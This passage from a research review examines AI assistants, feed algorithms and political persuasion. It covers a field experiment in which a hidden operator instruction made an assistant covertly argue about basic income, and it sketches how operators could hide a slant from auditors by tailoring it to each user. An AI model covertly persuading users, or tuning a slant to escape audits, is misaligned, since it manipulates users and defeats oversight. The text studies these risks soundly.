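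In the pilot, the effect on one belief lasted somewhat better than the rest. Participants who had heard the favorable case were less likely to agree that "scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health", and the difference was still about 0.1 SD after eight weeks. This item measures what people think others believe, so it is rare evidence on perceived prevalence, though it concerns scientists rather than the public. The researchers had not preregistered the pilot's analysis, and one item out of five could stand out by chance.

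More exposure to arguments about basic income did not produce a larger effect. The researchers used each participant's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to make those arguments. The third of participants with the most predicted chances later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions did not change more.

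This could mean that the effects of passing remarks do not accumulate, but the experiment was poorly suited to testing that. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the main result implies about 0.03 SD per conversation, and the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third. That difference is too small to detect reliably with some 850 people in each third. The result does count against the idea that repeated remarks reinforce each other until their combined effect matches that of one open conversation.

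### What covert persuasion costs the operator

Participants in the covert group rated the assistant higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them (by 0.13 SD) and for feeling biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. These differences were small, about 0.13 points each on a five-point scale, but larger than the 0.05-point change in opinion that the operator would have gained.

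The negative effects appeared only in what people said. Members of the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else, and their trust in the assistant did not fall. But the researchers were paying them to use it, so the experiment could not show whether dissatisfied customers would have left.

A more forceful approach would have been easier to spot. On the question about trying to persuade, the open conversation scored 1.55 SD above the chat about autumn. The researchers also had a model reply to the opening messages of 437 covert conversations under the instruction for open persuasion. A reward model scored the original covert replies 0.41 SD higher than these new ones. A company that wants more influence may have to accept a product people like less, at least if it relies on instructions alone.

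### Survey effects and effects in the world

In 1959, long before chatbots, the psychologist Carl Hovland published an article on why experiments and surveys gave conflicting results about attitude change. Velez and colleagues note that experiments with other forms of persuasion have since continued to find larger effects than researchers find outside experiments. Their study is unusual because it measured both effects in the same sample, on the same issue and with the same questions, so differences in participants or scales cannot explain the gap.

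Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency already has access to highly persuasive AI and that there is no evidence of it working in real-world use.

The absence of visible effects is only weak evidence that there are none. A shift of one percentage point is smaller than the usual error of a political poll, and nobody would know which conversations had caused it. If 100 million people used an assistant with such an instruction, a one-point shift would amount to a million people. The field experiment can neither confirm nor rule out a shift of that size.

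### From basic income to fringe claims

Basic income is not a fringe idea. Velez and colleagues point out that politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed something similar, so a participant could change their mind without breaking with their party. The researchers expect even smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections, where people have firmer opinions and hear from both sides. By that reasoning, a remark in favor of the replacement theory should move most people less than a remark about basic income did.

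An assistant would also have fewer chances to bring up the theory, because immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. At 65 conversations per person, the average participant would have had about 0.2 conversations about immigration in eight weeks. Even an assistant that brought up the theory in every one of them would have done so about a tenth as often as the assistant in the experiment mentioned basic income.

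Without an instruction from the operator, the expected average effect is tiny. Suppose that one in 20 answers about immigration lends the theory support, as in the first section's invented table. About one participant in 100 would then see such an answer in eight weeks. If it moved them by 0.068 SD, the average shift across all participants would be about 0.0007 SD, or a fiftieth of the smallest effect the experiment could detect. The 0.068 SD figure comes from a different issue, and the estimate averages over people with very different habits. Someone who asks about immigration every evening could receive dozens of such answers.

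Other features of the study could make its result a poor guide in one direction or the other:

| Feature of the experiment | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations | More openings than in ordinary use |
| The digest and home page suggested economic topics | More openings than in ordinary use |
| The assistant raised the subject at most once per conversation, and briefly | Less persuasion than a determined operator could attempt |
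| Participants knew they might encounter persuasive information | Less persuasion, if it put them on guard |
| They had used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand | Less persuasion, if trust takes longer to develop |

The payments may have distorted the topics less than one might expect. A keyword count found that 0.74% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms, not far from the 0.51% Anthropic found with a different method. The participants were less typical, with about 51% registered as Democrats, compared with 39% of voters in the three states. They had also voted more often in past elections, and politically engaged people tend to be harder to persuade.

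A more basic difference is that the assistant always argued against what the user already thought. When people casually encounter a fringe claim, the most susceptible may be those who already half believe it, and an answer supporting the claim would push them further in the direction they already lean. Only 99 of the 3,160 participants were both neutral and in the covert group, so the study provides little evidence about undecided people. It found no sign that the effect depended on how strongly people felt at the start, but because the average effect was so small, it could have detected only a very large difference.

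A determined operator could use methods that the researchers did not. It could train a model to be more persuasive, which worked in the survey experiments, instead of relying on a system prompt. It could steer the assistant's web searches toward partisan pages, so that the slant seemed to come from outside sources. Or it could tilt answers on many subjects slightly to the left or right, so it would not have to wait for one particular topic to come up.

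Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in the assistant's answers. An auditor who regularly sent the same questions would see the answers become more political, and would have more chances to notice a slant that covered many topics. Detection would be harder if the slant depended on the user. In this experiment, the assistant supported basic income with some people and opposed it with others, so an auditor who pooled its answers might have noticed that the subject came up unusually often without finding a consistent position.

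## The disputed evidence on recommendation algorithms

Before chatbots became popular, critics worried that recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos to show a user, would lead people to fringe politics. They feared that someone would watch a mild video, the system would suggest a slightly stronger one, and after many such steps the person would be watching material they would never have looked for. Researchers have tested this idea on several platforms, and much of what they disagree about also matters for AI assistants.

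### The rabbit-hole hypothesis

In a 2018 opinion piece in The New York Times, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos and might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

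This escalation is known as a rabbit hole. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a filter bubble, in which the system keeps offering what a person already likes without making it more extreme. In a rabbit hole, the suggestions must match the person's tastes and become more extreme over time. To radicalize anyone, the videos must then change what that person thinks. Most studies test only one of these steps, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between them.

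### Comment trails on YouTube

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined whether people moved from milder to more extreme channels. It sorted political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed topics such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. "Alt-lite" channels denied being white supremacist but often flirted with related ideas, including the Great Replacement. "Alt-right" channels promoted fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate.

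The researchers could not see what people watched, so they used 72 million comments instead. They identified people who had commented only on videos from the two milder communities and checked whether the same accounts later commented on Alt-right videos. Of those identified in 2017 who were still commenting in 2018, about 12% had gone on to comment on at least one Alt-right video, compared with about 4% of people who had commented only on large media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder communities.

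Commenting on a video does not always mean agreeing with it, but the researchers read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that criticized the video. The larger problem is that comment histories do not show why someone moved from one channel to another. The algorithm may have suggested the new channel, or the person may have heard about it from a friend or followed a guest from one show to another. Joe Rogan, for example, interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer.

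People also moved in the other direction. Among those who commented only on Alt-right channels in 2017 and were still active in 2018, about 45% commented on Alt-lite videos that year. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Alt-lite channels were far larger and so easier to come across. Still, a pipeline that carried people only toward the extreme would not produce this much movement back.

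To examine the algorithm itself, the researchers collected YouTube's suggestions in mid-2019 and simulated a user who clicked on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated user reached an Alt-right channel within five steps about once in 25 attempts when following suggested channels, and about once in 2,000 when following suggested videos. These suggestions were not personalized, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could not say what YouTube would have shown someone with a long history of watching such material.

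### Bots that copy a real viewer

To measure the algorithm's influence, researchers need to know what a viewer would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) built this comparison from the browsing records of a large American panel. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

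For each history, four bots logged in to separate YouTube accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos in the original order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three each followed a simple rule instead. One always took the top sidebar suggestion, another picked a sidebar suggestion at random, and the third picked a homepage video at random.

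The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and compared the averages. Suppose a person's own next 60 videos averaged 0.20 to the right of center, and the bot that always took the top suggestion averaged 0.08. The researchers would attribute the 0.12 gap to the person's preferences. If the bot's average were further to the right than the person's, they would attribute the excess to the algorithm.

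On average, the bots that relied on YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos, so there was no sign of gradual escalation. People who watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more of them, but bots with the same history that then followed the suggestions watched fewer than those people did. The run of videos seems to have reflected a change in the person's interests, not an overreaction by the algorithm.

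A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Bots watched far-right videos, then switched to videos from a moderate user's viewing history. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after about 30 moderate ones, but the homepage still showed a few after 90.

The main result is easy to overstate. For someone who watches mostly far-right channels, almost any selection from a site as varied as YouTube will be milder than their own choices. An algorithm can therefore be a moderating influence by this measure and still recommend some far-right videos. The method also doesn't account for the possibility that earlier recommendations helped form the person's preferences. The bots ran in 2023, four years after YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less "borderline" content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to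 the period after that change, because nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier version.

### Who watches extremist channels

Bots cannot show how many people encounter extremist videos. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, including the suggestions YouTube showed them. They used lists from earlier research to label some channels "extremist", such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and others "alternative", meaning they tried to legitimize discredited views by presenting them as marginalized. The best known alternative channel was Joe Rogan's.

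Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. About 85% of views of extremist videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel, and about half followed a visit to a page outside YouTube.

These viewers also tended to have high levels of gender and racial resentment, which most of them had reported in a survey two years earlier. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and one with the highest score for 383 minutes. The recorded viewing cannot have caused the resentment, because the survey came first, but videos watched before 2018 could have contributed.

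Chen, Nyhan and colleagues then defined the rabbit hole precisely and counted how often it occurred. Each row of the table adds a condition to those in the row above.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
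| The participant did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The participant did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last row is the closest this research comes to measuring casual exposure, and whether 3% is reassuring depends on the size of the audience. If the same share applied to 100 million people, 3 million would follow such a recommendation within a few months. But people who watched an extremist video without subscribing to any extremist channel averaged only 0.04 minutes of viewing a week, or between two and three seconds.

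Subscriptions do not entirely rule out the algorithm's influence either. Someone who subscribed in 2017 after following a recommendation would appear in the 2020 data as a person who sought out the channel. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that the people most open to such videos may have been radicalized before YouTube changed its algorithm.

### Automated viewers that drifted to the right

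The most extensive audit of YouTube found more cause for concern. It used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that pose as users. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an early version of the work, argues that audits with untrained sock puppets probably underestimate the problem, because those accounts have no viewing history for YouTube to base its suggestions on. The researchers therefore trained each account by having it watch videos from one part of the political spectrum.

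*New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023) describes the published results from 100,000 of these accounts. For accounts trained on far-right videos, the first suggestion on the homepage matched their politics 65.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for far-left accounts. As accounts followed the "Up Next" suggestions, only the right-leaning ones became more likely to stay with like-minded videos. The suggestions became only slightly more extreme, but 36.1% of accounts received at least one suggestion from a list of channels known for extremist or conspiratorial content.

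Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who had led the study of comment trails and also worked on the counterfactual bots, praised the audit's scale and quality but objected that its accounts lacked real people's histories and that real users "do not blindly follow recommendations". A bot that always accepts the next video can measure where the recommendations lead, but not whether people would follow them.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain how both sets of findings could be right. In the model, blindly following recommendations leads to niche content, including extreme videos. Most simulated users get little value from such content, so they rarely choose it when they have alternatives. The algorithm learns from their choices and may then recommend it less. An audit could therefore reach extreme videos by a route that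 few people take.

### Changing the recommendations people see

None of this establishes how recommendations affect people's opinions. Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose four more, each from a set of four suggestions. For half of the participants, three suggestions took the same side as the previous video and one took the other. The rest saw two from each side. Liberals and conservatives started with a video that suited their views, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

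The slanted suggestions raised the share of like-minded videos that participants chose by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. But nearly all the effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were small shifts of 3 and 5 points on a 100-point scale.

In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose what to watch. They saw a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, as in a rabbit hole. The escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions.

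The main limit of these experiments is that people spent only about 23 minutes on the site, whereas Tufekci described what happens to people who use YouTube for months or years. Liu and colleagues note that much shorter videos have changed opinions in other experiments, so an immediate effect was plausible. They also caution that they could have missed a small, highly susceptible group. For ethical reasons, they avoided topics such as white nationalism, so the results concern ordinary policy questions.

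Another limit is that the treatment was weak. Each person made four choices, so an increase of 6 to 12 percentage points means about a quarter to a half of one extra like-minded video per person, on average. The experiments could reliably detect only shifts of at least 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, so they might have missed the effect of a slant as subtle as that of GPT-4o's default history summaries, which moved opinion by 2.5 points.

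The opening video did have some effect on moderates. Those who started with a conservative video and then got slanted suggestions ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, moderates' opinions also differed modestly depending on which side they were assigned to watch. The videos people were assigned seem to have mattered more than the suggestions they could choose from.

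### Turning a feed's algorithm off

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the latest posts first. According to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

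Their political attitudes did not change detectably. Princeton University (2023) describes a similar result when researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the result of another of the Meta experiments, which reduced content from sources that shared the user's politics.

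Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the study period, so users who kept the algorithmic feed were not seeing its usual version. The usual version might have affected them differently.

### Turning it on

An experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* helps to explain these null results. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered the rest. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, some had switched the algorithm on, some had switched it off, and the rest had kept the feed they already used.

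| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on, in SD | Effect of switching it off, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations into Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All of these attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

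All four shifts in attitudes after switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. People who switched it on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

The algorithm favored conservative posts and posts by political activists, and showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would then have continued to see in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

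This could explain why switching the algorithm off changed nothing. People who had used it for years had already followed the accounts it promoted, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts. The same may be true of the Facebook and Instagram users. If so, the Meta experiments show that removing an algorithm for three months does not undo its influence, but not how much influence it had.

The explanation is plausible but not fully tested, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. The people who switched it on had all chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. They were also a minority of the sample, about 1,200 people, and fewer than half of them let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

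The X experiment conflicts less with Meta's results when the same outcomes are compared. It did not change partisanship or hostility between parties either, but it did change opinions on current events, which may be less settled. The platforms also differ, and an algorithm that favors one side can shift average opinion in a way that one favoring both would not.

X's algorithm still favored right-leaning posts after the 2024 election. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,120 accounts run on X that November, each controlled by a language model playing a person with set political views. The algorithmic feed showed these accounts more posts that were toxic, political or right-leaning than the chronological feed did, but not significantly more left-leaning posts.

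Feeds can also make people slightly less hostile. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. It tested five alternative algorithms, with changes such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding credible news. These reduced hostility between parties by an average of 0.03 SD, but had no detectable effect on people's estimates of how much support there was for political violence, one of the few measures of perceived prevalence in this research.

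### How an assistant differs from a feed

A feed presents content as soon as someone opens the app, while a conversation with an assistant usually begins with the user's question. This makes an accidental encounter with a fringe claim less likely, but a claim inside an answer is harder to avoid. On YouTube, a person sees a title and a thumbnail and can pick something else. The student looking for immigration figures could not have declined the sentence about replacement before reading it, because it came with the information the student had asked for. In this respect, an answer is more like the opening video in the experiments by Liu and colleagues than like a recommendation.

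The small, resentful audience that accounts for most viewing of extremist videos on YouTube would also find it harder to get the same material from most assistants. On YouTube, these viewers can subscribe to a channel that produces it every week. A mainstream assistant asked for the same message will usually rebut it, though it may give way over a long conversation, or the user may move to a product like Gab's Arya.

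Feeds show people much more political content they didn't ask for than AI assistants do. About half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political, and switching to it from the chronological feed raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points. For someone who reads 100 posts a day, that would add about 140 conservative posts over seven weeks. In the field experiment with a hidden instruction, the assistant mentioned basic income a little more than twice per person in eight weeks.

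That difference in quantity may help explain why X's algorithm moved opinion by 0.12 SD and the covert assistant by only 0.034 SD. The comparison is rough because the experiments covered different issues and people. The assistant also argued against each user's existing view, while the algorithm mostly moved people who were already open to conservative messages. But both figures are intention-to-treat effects, so they are more comparable than most results in this field.

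Feeds can also prolong exposure, since a user who follows an activist once gets new posts every day. An assistant's nearest equivalent is stored memory, which tilted ChatGPT's election answers only slightly in the Princeton study. A memory can influence replies to relevant questions, but it does not send the user political messages in between. This may be why the effect of the pilot on social media and mental health had largely disappeared after nine weeks. An assistant that sends a daily news digest would be closer to a feed, especially if it chose the stories from past conversations.

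Posts on social media usually show how other people have reacted. In the X experiment, posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. A user who sees a fringe claim there may also see that thousands of people approve of it. An assistant's answer normally doesn't show other people's reactions, so it gives the user less reason to think a view is popular, unless the text says that "some commentators" or "many people" hold it. Grok's public replies on X are a partial exception, although usually few people besides the person who asked see them.

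### What carries over to research on assistants

The dispute about YouTube suggests reading chatbot audits with caution. An analyst who presses a chatbot on an extremist topic for ten prompts resembles a bot that accepts every YouTube recommendation. To learn how many people follow recommendations that way, researchers needed ordinary users' browsing records and surveys of what those users already believed. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations provides data somewhat like the browsing records, but it doesn't include surveys of users' prior beliefs.

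Averages can also hide effects on a very small group. If extremist use of assistants were as concentrated as extremist viewing on YouTube, only about 15 of the 2,566 people in the covert persuasion experiment's main comparison would have been among the heaviest users. Even a large change in their opinions would barely have moved the average. To study such users, researchers would have to recruit them deliberately, much as Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately selected viewing histories.

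The X result also gives a reason to study people when they first adopt an assistant. If researchers took a slanted assistant away from people who had used it for years and found no change in their opinions, the assistant might still have influenced them earlier. The covert persuasion experiment avoided this problem by introducing the slant instead of removing it. But many participants had already used other assistants, and the experiment could not measure any effects those products had already had.

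Experiments on individual users also leave the supply of content unchanged, so they miss any effect an algorithm has on what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made users feel worse about their political opponents than posts in a chronological feed did. It also notes that such an algorithm may encourage people to write more divisive posts, which would reach users in every group of an experiment. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalization combined with rewards for engagement increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content.

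Assistants also create incentives for publishers. The operators of partisan sites that pose as local news benefit when a chatbot cites their sites, whether or not anyone visits them directly. If more people publish fringe material for chatbots to find, it will also appear in search results and in the answers of competing products. An experiment that gives half of its participants a different assistant would miss this effect, because the added material would reach both groups.

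## Whether private answers can change what is acceptable to say

A fringe view can spread in public without anyone changing their mind if people who already hold it stop hiding it. Suppose the student with the immigration slide has long suspected that the replacement theory is true but has never said so in class. The assistant's answer could make the student more willing to mention that suspicion without changing it.

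The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of concealment preference falsification. When many people do it, each can misjudge what the others think, which is known as pluralistic ignorance. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. Correcting such a mistake can change public behavior quickly, even if private opinions stay the same.

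### News about what other people think

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested this in 2018 with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Participants read three facts about the area, and were randomly assigned to read, as one of them, either that Donald Trump had won it in 2016 or that Hillary Clinton had. Both versions were true, because Trump had won the wider metropolitan area and Clinton had won the county around the city.

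The researchers then offered each participant a dollar to authorize a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants to reduce both legal and illegal immigration. The description of the group quoted its founder's view that "European-American society" needs a European-American majority to survive. The researchers promised half of the participants anonymity. They told the others that their individual decisions would appear on a website for participants from the area and hinted that their names might appear too, though they never published any names.

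| Who participants heard had won | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 30% | 20% |
| Trump | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump raised public donations by 13 percentage points and left private ones almost unchanged. If the news had made people more hostile to immigration, private donations should have risen too. But with about 400 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a change in private donations of up to about 6 points.

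Participants who heard that Trump had won also guessed that 50% of local voters agreed with the founder's statement, while other participants guessed 43%. They made this guess after deciding about the donation, so some donors may have inflated it to justify their decision. But in another experiment, the researchers directly varied how popular anti-Muslim views seemed and found a similar pattern.

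The same news affected how other people treated the donors. In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats each decided how to divide $2 with someone who had made the donation. They gave an average of $0.88 if the person had donated publicly in an area Trump had won, and between $0.78 and $0.81 otherwise. In that first group, 8% gave nothing, compared with 18% to 22% in the others. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that a public donor in such an area might just be going along with the neighbors. The Democrats may have been more lenient because they were less sure what the donor believed, rather than because they approved of the donation.

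### Seats in parliament and court rulings

Election results can also change what people admit to an interviewer. Valentim compared radical right parties that had narrowly passed the legal threshold for entering parliament with parties that had narrowly missed it. For every ten people who had voted for such a party, four to five more admitted it in a survey if the party had won seats. In a summary on an LSE blog, Valentim gives the figure as three to four. After the UK Independence Party (UKIP) entered the British parliament, the increase was two in ten.

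The threshold estimate applies to small parties near the cutoff. It can't hold for radical right parties in general, because surveys capture about 80% of their vote on average.

An election result shows how many others support a party, while a seat in parliament may also signal that supporting the party has become respectable. Valentim's results fit the respectability explanation better, because the effect was stronger in interviews held later after the election. News about vote totals should have affected people at once, but they may need time to notice that a party has become part of ordinary politics.

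Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied a similar official signal in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). They surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the June 2015 ruling that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. After the ruling, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, perceptions changed among both liberals and conservatives.

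Everyone in the survey lived through the same ruling, so there was no comparison group. Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment with more than 1,600 people before the decision, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Reading predictions of a favorable ruling led people to think support was more widespread, but it also made their own attitudes more favorable. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a later study in which bias fell after states legalized same-sex marriage, most sharply in states that had passed the law themselves. Perceived norms can thus change before attitudes do, but sometimes attitudes change as well.

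Elections and court rulings are also public, so people know that others have heard about them. A field experiment in Mexico by Eric Arias suggests that this shared knowledge matters. Some people listened privately to a radio drama opposing violence against women, while others heard it in a public broadcast and could assume that their neighbors had heard it too. Arias found no evidence that private listening changed attitudes, but the public broadcast increased rejection of violence.

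### Reasons that a speaker can quote

People may also voice an unpopular view more readily when they can give a respectable reason for it. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) call such a reason "social cover". They first tested the idea on liberal Twitter users who opposed the movement to cut police funding. Only a quarter of Democrats privately favored such cuts at the time, but opposing them in public could seem racially intolerant.

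Participants read a Washington Post article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that more police officers lead to less violent crime. Those who then joined a campaign against defunding the police read the article again and decided whether to post a tweet that linked to it. The tweet truthfully said either that they had seen the article before joining, which implied that it might have persuaded them, or that they had seen it after joining.

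Of the 1,058 people in the two rounds of this experiment, 66% agreed to post the "before" version and 55% the "after" version. Everyone had read the same article, so its persuasiveness cannot explain the gap. The wording made no such difference for tweets about saving the Amazon rainforest or abolishing daylight saving time, which carry little stigma.

The excuse also partly worked on the audience. Each of 1,040 Democrats and independents saw one of the tweets. Of those who saw the "before" wording, 40% denied the tweet's author a $1 bonus, compared with 47% of those who saw the "after" wording.

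For conservatives, the researchers used a tweet supporting the immediate deportation of all illegal immigrants from Mexico. Its source was a Fox News clip in which Tucker Carlson claimed that illegal immigrants commit far more violent crime than citizens. The share willing to post the tweet rose from 47% to 64% when the wording implied that the clip had come first, so the source apparently doesn't have to be a scholar to have this effect.

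The source still has to seem able to change someone's mind. If only intolerant people read a website, quoting it will confirm the audience's suspicion that the speaker is intolerant. When the researchers left out the criminologist's credentials and the reference to scientific evidence, the cover seemed to work about half as well, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference.

Reasons that people can quote can make it easier to express even a view that few people hold. In the Pittsburgh experiment, people expressed the view more freely because it appeared to be popular. Someone who quotes an article needs only a plausible excuse, so quotable reasons are more relevant to fringe claims.

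### Repeated falsehoods and moral judgment

Repetition may also reduce disapproval. In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2020) showed people six fabricated political headlines. They later mixed these with six new ones, told participants that all twelve were false, and asked them to rate how unethical it would be to publish each one, from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, 138 people rated headlines they had already seen four times at 66.4 on average, compared with 70.4 for new ones. They were also slightly more inclined to "like" and share the repeated headlines, and less inclined to block an acquaintance who posted them. Because of the warning, repetition did not make the headlines seem more accurate (the illusory truth effect). In a second experiment with 796 people, seeing a headline once before lowered the rating from 77.1 to 75.7.

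These effects are small, and participants still strongly disapproved of publishing the headlines. They matter here because a rebuttal may not prevent them. After an assistant explains that the replacement theory is false, the user might believe it less but also find it slightly less shocking the next time someone brings it up. Effron and Raj tested identical headlines within one sitting, so it is unknown whether this happens with a paraphrased claim weeks later.

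Asking people to think about the ethics of sharing might help reduce the spread of false headlines. In *Moral Deliberation Reduces People’s Intentions to Share Headlines*, participants in five experiments listed reasons why sharing a headline would be ethical or unethical. This made them less willing to share false headlines, including those flagged as false.

### From these studies to an assistant's answer

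Applied to assistants, these findings suggest a chain of events that researchers could test one link at a time.

| Link | Closest evidence | What a test with assistants would measure |
|---|---|---|
| A user holds a fringe view but hides it | About a fifth of the radical right vote is missing from surveys | How many users conceal such views |
| An answer makes the view seem more common, or supplies a reason to quote | Election news in Pittsburgh, articles linked in tweets | Users' guesses about other people, and the reasons they remember |
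| The user voices the view | Public donations and tweets | What users say or post afterward |
| Listeners object less | Money given to donors, bonuses denied to authors of tweets | Reactions to someone who quotes a chatbot |

A private answer is weak evidence of what other people think. An election result, by contrast, sums up millions of secret votes and is common knowledge. The student's classmates have not seen the assistant's answer, so the student has little reason to expect them to be more accepting of the view. Arias's results suggest that private messages may do little to change norms for this reason. But an answer can report a poll, which may make a user who holds the view feel less alone, or more alone if they had overestimated its support.

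The assistant may have more influence as a source to quote. People of all political views use ChatGPT, so mentioning it does not mark the speaker as an extremist, whereas quoting Gab's Arya might. The student could say, "I was only looking up the numbers, and this came up." Finding the theory by accident should be a good excuse for raising it. But listeners may not think a chatbot is credible, or may suspect that the student asked a leading question. A remark that "some commentators" hold a view is also a much poorer excuse than a criminologist's evidence. An assistant that argued for the theory with selected facts would give the student a better one.

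Public chatbot replies are closer than private answers to the signals in the norm studies. For example, a sympathizer could have linked to Grok's 2025 posts on X about "white genocide", though few people usually see such replies. A screenshot can also give a private answer an audience. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot widened the range of arguments in online discussions, even when participants knew it was an AI. But a wider range of arguments does not necessarily mean more tolerance for stigmatized ones.

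### What chatbot experiments have measured so far

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether using a chatbot makes people more willing to voice a stigmatized political view, or more accepting of others who do. Some recent studies have measured related outcomes.

Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk with chatbots that opposed their most polarized views. When the chatbot listened and acknowledged their points, participants became more willing to talk with people who disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues also asked about willingness to talk with the political group that their chatbot represented. Both studies measured willingness to talk with an opponent, which someone can do without revealing an opinion that would lose them friends.

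*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) came closer to testing how private chat affects public discussion. Participants prepared for an online discussion with a chatbot, and those whose chatbot opposed their opinion were more likely to change it during the discussion, in front of others. The study did not measure whether participants became more willing to break a norm.

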